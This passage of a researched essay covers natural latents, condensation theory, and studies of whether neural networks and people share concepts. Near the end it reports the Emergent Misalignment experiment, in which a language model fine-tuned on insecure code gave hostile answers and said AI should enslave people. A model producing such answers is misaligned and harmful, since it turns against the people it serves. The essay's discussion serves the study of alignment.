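Others soon lowered C to 698 and then to 96, and a separate Lean proof showed that it can't be lower than 1.948. Lorell expects the best possible constant to be near the lower bound. A checked extension covers any number of observables, with a constant that depends on how many there are.

The theorem has to add the errors together. Suppose X₁ is a fair bit and X₂ is a copy that is wrong 10% of the time. A stochastic latent could reveal X₁ a random 1% of the time and nothing otherwise, which lowers the mediation error very slightly and adds about 0.005 bits of redundancy error. A deterministic latent can't reveal X₁ only occasionally, so if it lowers the mediation error at all, it has at least 0.47 bits of redundancy error. No constant would therefore work if the deterministic latent also had to mediate at least as well as the stochastic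 one.

The theorem proves in general what the 2025 paper had assumed, that whenever a good enough stochastic natural latent exists, so does a fairly good deterministic one. A constant latent has a total error of I(X₁;X₂), the information that the observables share, so the bound is useful only if the stochastic errors add up to less than 1/96 of that. Carol's two batches share just under 4 bits. The coin's bias mediates exactly, but each redundancy error is about half a bit, because doubling the number of flips narrows an estimate by a factor of √2. The errors total about 1 bit, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 96 bits. The bound would be useful for the coin if its constant were near 2.

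### What the theorems assume

Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about the two observables, which real minds never do. In June 2024, Wentworth and Lorell found that nearly the same predictions do not always lead to nearly the same natural latents, although they had wanted to show the opposite.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that carries a message of a million random bits. The channel either works and outputs the message, or is broken and outputs unrelated noise. Alice is almost sure that it works and Bob is almost sure that it is broken, but each allows a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ that the other is right. The usual measure of the distance between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of bits of evidence that data from one would provide against the other. Here the divergence is about 50 bits, which is tiny compared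 with the million-bit message. Yet Alice's natural latent is the entire message and Bob's is empty, and both have errors of about a billionth of a bit.

Some readers doubted that this was a defect. A short scientific paper can rightly change which concepts a researcher uses, and Alice and Bob do disagree about something important. A realistic mind might also keep separate latents for "working" and "broken" rather than find one for the mixture. These replies make the example less alarming, but a theorem that tolerates small disagreements is still missing, and it would matter most for AI. A very capable system would presumably predict many things better than people do. With such a theorem, its concepts would have to translate into human ones wherever its advantage was slight.

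Two results from 2024 partly repair the problem. In July, Wentworth and Lorell added a bound for one particular latent, constructed by redrawing each observable given all the others. The bound gets worse as the number of observables grows, and they described it as mediocre. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (August 2024) proves that a latent that stays natural when the proportions of a mixture change is also natural over each distribution in the mixture. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to understand what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car.

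Alice and Bob also have to divide the world in the same way, so the 2023 complaint about the choice of variables still applies to the new framework. In the earlier example with the four bits S, A, S and B, if Bob puts the two copies of S in one observable and A and B in the other, his observables are independent and the natural latent is empty. The division matters in less contrived cases too. One roll of a biased die reveals very little about the bias, but 500 rolls reveal a lot, so the bias is a much better natural latent over two batches of 500 than over 1,000 single rolls.

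Many distributions have no useful natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity that you can compute from either observable alone accounts for all the dependence between them. If a random bit is copied with a 10% chance of error, the copy shares 0.53 bits of information with the original, and the best deterministic latent has a total error of 0.47 bits, hardly better than having no latent. Wentworth and Lorell expect good natural latents where some quantity persists while everything else gets scrambled, as in a gas, but nobody has shown how much of the world is like that.

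### Condensation

An exact natural latent can also fail to exist when only some of the observables share a piece of information. Suppose X₁ and X₂ have a second common bit, T, and a third observable, X₃, consists of S and a private bit, C. A latent that mediates among all three must include T, because X₁ and X₂ share it. But you can't work out T from X₃, so there is no exact natural latent.

In 2025 Sam Eisenstat published a theory called condensation, which allows a separate latent for every group of observables. Abram Demski, another researcher, compared it to an information desk. The clerks keep their answers in notebooks, each labelled with one or more questions. When a visitor asks several questions at once, a clerk must fetch every notebook labelled with any of them. The aim is to keep the total length of the fetched notebooks low whatever the visitor asks.

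With the three observables above, the best arrangement puts S in a notebook labelled with all three questions, T in one labelled X₁ and X₂, and each private bit in its own notebook. Asking about X₃ then takes 2 bits, and asking about X₁ and X₂ together takes 4, exactly the information in each answer. If T went into the same notebook as S, every question about X₃ would take an extra bit. If T were written out twice, alongside A and alongside B, asking about X₁ and X₂ together would take an extra bit because T would be counted twice.

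Formally, the score of a set of observables is the sum of the entropies of all the latents that contribute to any of them. Each latent's entropy is conditional on the latents with wider labels, since a clerk who fetches a notebook always fetches those too. The score is at least the joint entropy of the observables. Eisenstat calls an arrangement perfect if it reaches this minimum for every set. He proved that any two perfect arrangements agree, in that you can compute a latent and all those with wider labels in one arrangement from the matching collection in the other. Imperfect arrangements agree more loosely, because information can leak into neighbouring latents.

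In March 2026 Gillen and Daniel Chiang worked out how the two theories are related. If you put a natural latent in the notebook with every label and each observable in its own notebook, you get a condensation with at most twice the error. Eisenstat's theorem then implies that two exact natural latents are functions of each other, which Theorem 1 also shows. So agreement between natural latents is a special case of agreement between condensations. Conversely, a good condensation yields a weaker kind of natural latent for any group of observables, which you can recover from all but one of them. It yields the full kind only where nearly all the information that the group shares is common to every member.

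Condensation therefore covers more of the world, but it keeps some of the same limits. It starts from a given set of variables, and a perfect arrangement requires that each shared latent be recoverable from any single observable it contributes to. Eisenstat has been looking for looser conditions that still force two people's latents to correspond. If two people divide a random walk at different points, each latent of one may correspond to a small group of the other's. He also doubts that the colours at different points of a visual scene meet even his approximate conditions, partly because latents for a tree's position and for the shape of one of its branches are too close in scale to separate cleanly.

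## Whether networks and people share concepts: measurements and disputes, 2024–26

While Wentworth and Lorell worked on theorems, other researchers were measuring whether different neural networks represent the world in similar ways. A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, which you can picture as a point in space. Because one network's numbers can't be compared directly with another's, researchers compare which inputs each network places close together. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued from such comparisons that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

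Huh and colleagues mainly measured similarity by taking each item's ten nearest neighbours in two networks and counting how many were the same. A score of 1 means every item has the same ten neighbours in both. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. The researchers then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. Better language models scored higher when compared with the vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. Chance would give about 0.01. The researchers left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a real difference.

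Huh and colleagues also described an idealised world in which convergence would be exact. Every event has exactly one image and one caption, so images occur together exactly as often as their captions do. Certain learners come to represent only these patterns of co-occurrence, and they would reach the same geometry from images as from captions. In Wentworth's terms, each event is an exact natural latent over its image and its caption, because either one is enough to identify it. But this holds only because they assumed that neither leaves anything out. Real captions omit most of what a picture shows, and an image can hardly convey a belief in freedom of speech, as Huh and colleagues acknowledged.

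### Re-testing the result

Some measures of similarity give higher scores to networks that use more numbers per input, even if the networks are unrelated. Deeper networks also tend to score higher because they have more layers to compare and researchers usually report the best match. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects in 204 pairs of vision and language models. They shuffled the captions among the images, repeated the whole search, and counted only the similarity above what the shuffled pairs produced. On a standard measure of overall geometry, the correction reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. On a measure of shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which items they place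 near each other, but not in the distances between items.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement extends beyond small neighbourhoods. The researchers linked all the items in each network into a single tree with the shortest possible total length and counted the links that two networks had in common. All 204 pairs shared more links than chance would explain. They then required the lengths to match too, reducing a link's weight by about 60% for a 10% mismatch. The neighbour score fell to 39% of its original value and the tree score to 35%. A stricter test is bound to lower the scores, but the tendency of larger models to agree more also weakened. The tree test is only partly independent of the neighbour test, because at least half the tree's links join an item to its nearest neighbour.

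The most serious challenge concerns the number of images searched. In a collection of about a thousand, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be almost any vehicle. Among millions, a vision model may find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the original 1,024 items but looked for their neighbours among 15 million. The score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or less than one shared neighbour in a hundred. Scores for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models fell far less.

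When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, agreement stayed steady as the collection grew. But 1% of 15 million is 150,000 items, so this is agreement about broad categories. The findings of Gröger and colleagues and of You and colleagues have the same limit, because both groups used the 1,024 pairs, and ten neighbours are about 1% of those.

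A language model can't match a car's pose if the caption doesn't mention it. Koepke and colleagues therefore had an AI model write captions of up to 500 words for photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into categories. Longer captions improved agreement between image and text models, but the gains stopped at 100–250 words. On a measure that ranks every pair of photographs by similarity, image and text models then agreed only 51–58% as well as vision models agreed with each other. In the same experiment, the figure within a single category was 77–85%, about the same as the 84% for averages of whole categories (0.79 against 0.94), which makes the contrast between coarse and fine structure less sharp.

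Koepke and colleagues also used 55 language models to check whether language models were getting closer to vision models as they improved. Recent models that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge were no closer to the vision models, although the trend partly continued on tests of common sense and text prediction. This counts against the prediction that more capable models will keep converging. However, the study held the vision models fixed and left open what would happen if language and vision models improved together.

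### Translating between models

In 2023 Jenner and colleagues worried that one mind's concepts might exist in another in a form too scrambled to translate. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tested something close to this with models that turn a passage of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They trained a translator on a million passages embedded by one model and a million different passages embedded by another, so it never saw the same passage in both forms. Training rewarded translations that looked like the second model's real embeddings, could be translated back to the original, and kept the distances between passages.

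When Jha and colleagues translated embeddings of new passages between text models built on different base networks, the result was closest to the correct embedding, out of 8,192, between 82% and 100% of the time. Without translation, the success rate was about zero. This is strong evidence that the embeddings of such models share structure. But the translator had learned from passages linked to Wikipedia, and on medical records it succeeded only 1% to 60% of the time for the same pairs of models. Translations to or from CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, succeeded 0% to 72% of the time. Training was also unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several runs.

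Embeddings describe whole passages, but the natural abstraction hypothesis is about individual concepts. Researchers look for individual concepts with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite another network's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of the features respond to something recognisable, such as legal language. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) compared these features across language models of different sizes and found that they matched most closely in the middle layers.

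Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (*SharedSAE*, 2026) trained a single dictionary of features for four small language models from different developers. It kept 96.6% of the explanatory power of four separate dictionaries, and its features behaved much more alike across models than the best-matched features from separately trained dictionaries. Some of this agreement comes from the training, which rewarded the dictionary for reconstructing one model's activations from another's features. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a similar dictionary for four families of language models. For a typical feature among 590 candidates, two models shared 57% of the inputs that activated it most strongly.

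These dictionaries also vary with the random starting point of their training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only that starting point and kept the network and data the same. In one case, with about 131,000 features, only 30% appeared in both versions. If networks use a fixed set of discrete concepts, as Wentworth expects, a good abstraction thermometer should find the same ones every time. Either sparse autoencoders are a poor thermometer or the concepts are less discrete than he thinks.

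Testing Wentworth's claim of human-compatibility also requires comparing networks with people. Huh and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that language models arrange colour words much as people perceive the colours, and they got roughly the same arrangement from how often colours occur together in photographs. They also cited studies in which networks resembled the brain's visual system or produced measures of image similarity that agreed with people's judgements. The colour result is striking because the language models were trained only on text. But much of that text was written by people who see colour, so the result doesn't show that a mind without human data would arrange colours in the same way.

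### Convergence caused by training

Huh and colleagues suggested three reasons for convergence: doing many tasks well leaves fewer representations to choose from, larger models are better at finding the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) found another cause in deep linear networks, where each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. These networks are simple enough to solve exactly.

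Suppose two layers turn an input x into W₂W₁x. You can distort the numbers between the layers with any invertible matrix M and undo the distortion in the next layer, since (W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁)x gives the same output. Infinitely many networks therefore perform equally well with different internal geometries. Training proceeds in small steps, each based on a random sample of the data, and the resulting noise favours some of these networks over others. Ziyin and Chuang proved that, in their model, two networks of different widths and depths, trained on different data, end up with the same geometry in every pair of layers, up to rotation and overall scale. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), which contains the underlying theorem, notes that the equivalent networks all compute the same function and are equally simple, so a preference for simplicity can't explain the result.

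The proof implies at least six ways convergence can fail. According to a summary of Ziyin and Chuang by the research institute IAIFI, these failures can come from unrelated training data, some constraints on a network's design, and training on the whole dataset at every step, which removes the noise. Practical networks are not linear, so the theorem does not cover them directly. But it shows that two networks can agree perfectly because of how people train them. The data determine what the networks compute, and the noise selects one of many ways to represent it.

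Network design can also produce agreement. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights were more alike than trained ones. One possible reason is that an untrained network roughly preserves similarities among its inputs, so two such networks given the same text will agree without having learned anything. Shuffling the inputs, as Gröger and colleagues did, would not remove this agreement. Network design is less likely to explain the match between images and captions, which have little in common on the surface, so the low scores between vision and language models are better evidence of learned convergence than many higher scores between two language models.

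### What similar geometry can show

Two networks can arrange their inputs in the same way without having the same concept. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations can't establish what a representation is about, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. If two networks respond to every tree and to plastic Christmas trees, their shared feature might stand for trees or for anything tree-shaped, and their agreement is consistent with either. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but objects to the Platonic explanation. An event in the world is not itself a representation, so it is unclear what it would mean for representations to converge on it.

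The measurements don't test natural latents either, because they compare neighbours, while the two conditions in *Natural Latents* are about information. Two networks could both record a gas's temperature exactly but group different samples as neighbours, because one gives temperature much more weight. A low score is therefore weaker evidence against Wentworth than it seems. Two networks could also have the same neighbours, and so score high, without either containing a latent that meets the conditions.

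A direct test would take a candidate latent found inside a network and measure its mediation and redundancy errors over two observables, such as the left and right halves of many photographs. None of the studies above did this, and the numerical example in Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper used Carol's coin, not a trained network.

### The world or the observer

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when two systems share abstractions, it is almost entirely because they have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. Martín Soto, an alignment researcher, had already raised a similar objection in a 2024 conversation with Wentworth.

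The main example is a game on a board of 36 black and white squares. One program scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and another for making the outer rim white and the middle black. If both have too little memory to treat every square separately, the first will probably form the categories "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "middle". The programs have the same world, senses and constraints, but they form different concepts because their goals differ.

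Wentworth agreed that the environments must be similar. He thought the senses could differ if the systems were capable enough, since people can't see infrared or radio waves but found both concepts useful as their technology improved. He did not think constraints or goals had to be similar, and said that if systems that differ in these ways failed to converge, it would be one of the clearest refutations of the hypothesis. He did think the systems must be general-purpose and highly capable. In his view, any correct reasoning that takes little computation uses natural abstractions, although a weaker or more specialised system may use only some of them.

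The board game doesn't refute this version. The squares start out random, so none of them carries information about the others, and by Wentworth's definitions the board has no useful abstractions to share. A commenter added that if both programs played on one board, each would need the other's categories to predict the other's moves. By the same reasoning, an AI that deals with people has to learn at least some of their concepts, whatever its goals are. But Wentworth's requirement of general capability makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because its defenders can always say that systems that failed to converge were not yet capable enough. The levelling-off that Koepke and colleagues found is awkward for him, but it does not meet his standard for a refutation, since their language models had similar designs and training.

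Today's models also learn from photographs, text and code that people made, mostly about things of human size that people thought worth recording. Adding satellite images or medical scans broadens the data, but people chose the instruments and targets too. Agreement between models could therefore reflect the structure of the world, the structure of human records or both. Huh and colleagues acknowledged a related bias, since researchers often try to build systems that resemble people and may overlook other kinds of intelligence.

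Wentworth answers with the example of a box of gas, where the same few quantities let any observer predict the gas's future. Even in this example, his strongest, some choices depend on the observer. Whether a physicist counts the mixing of two gases as an increase in entropy depends on whether she can tell them apart. The example is also weak evidence about the concepts in a language model. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train capable systems with different senses and goals in the same environment, without giving them human descriptions of it.

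### Values and alien concepts

Shared human data matters even more for human values, a part of the hypothesis Wentworth is less certain about. Some of the most suggestive evidence about "good" comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which was not designed to study that concept. Jan Betley and colleagues trained the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, sometimes saying that AI should enslave people. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so it depended on the apparent intent behind the code.

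One interpretation is that the model had linked many kinds of good behaviour, so training against one of them weakened the rest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who is generally pessimistic about AI, called the finding possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far, for roughly that reason. If "good" is a compact concept in the model, people might be able to find it and aim the model at it, as Wentworth hopes.

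Another interpretation is that the model had learned to imitate many kinds of people and began to act like a malicious one. Researchers at OpenAI supported this in 2025, when they found an internal feature associated with morally dubious characters that they could use to strengthen or weaken the effect. The two interpretations are compatible, but the second attributes the link between insecure code and cruelty to the way people write about villains, so a system trained only on data from physical sensors might never connect them. The experiment is also a warning about relying on shared concepts, because a model that could evidently tell good behaviour from bad began to behave badly after training on only a few thousand examples.

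In 2024 Wentworth wrote that much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky about AI seemed to come down to natural abstraction. When he assumed the hypothesis was false, his own view came close to Yudkowsky's pessimism. Yudkowsky had written in 2022 that an AI would be utterly alien and would not build its thoughts from human concepts. His reply to Wentworth was less absolute. He expected some overlap in concepts used to predict the natural world, such as electrons, but more difference in concepts about action, and the most in concepts that involve the AI's own workings. For instance, an AI might have no concept of "easy to understand", because ease is not a feature of its environment. A commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* took Yudkowsky to accept that some abstractions are natural while insisting that others are not.

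The comparisons of images with captions mostly concern visible objects, where Yudkowsky also expects some overlap, so they do little to settle the disagreement. Human values depend heavily on concepts such as effort, consent and obligation. Language models use these words fluently, but because they learned them from people, this is poor evidence of which concepts an AI would form by itself.
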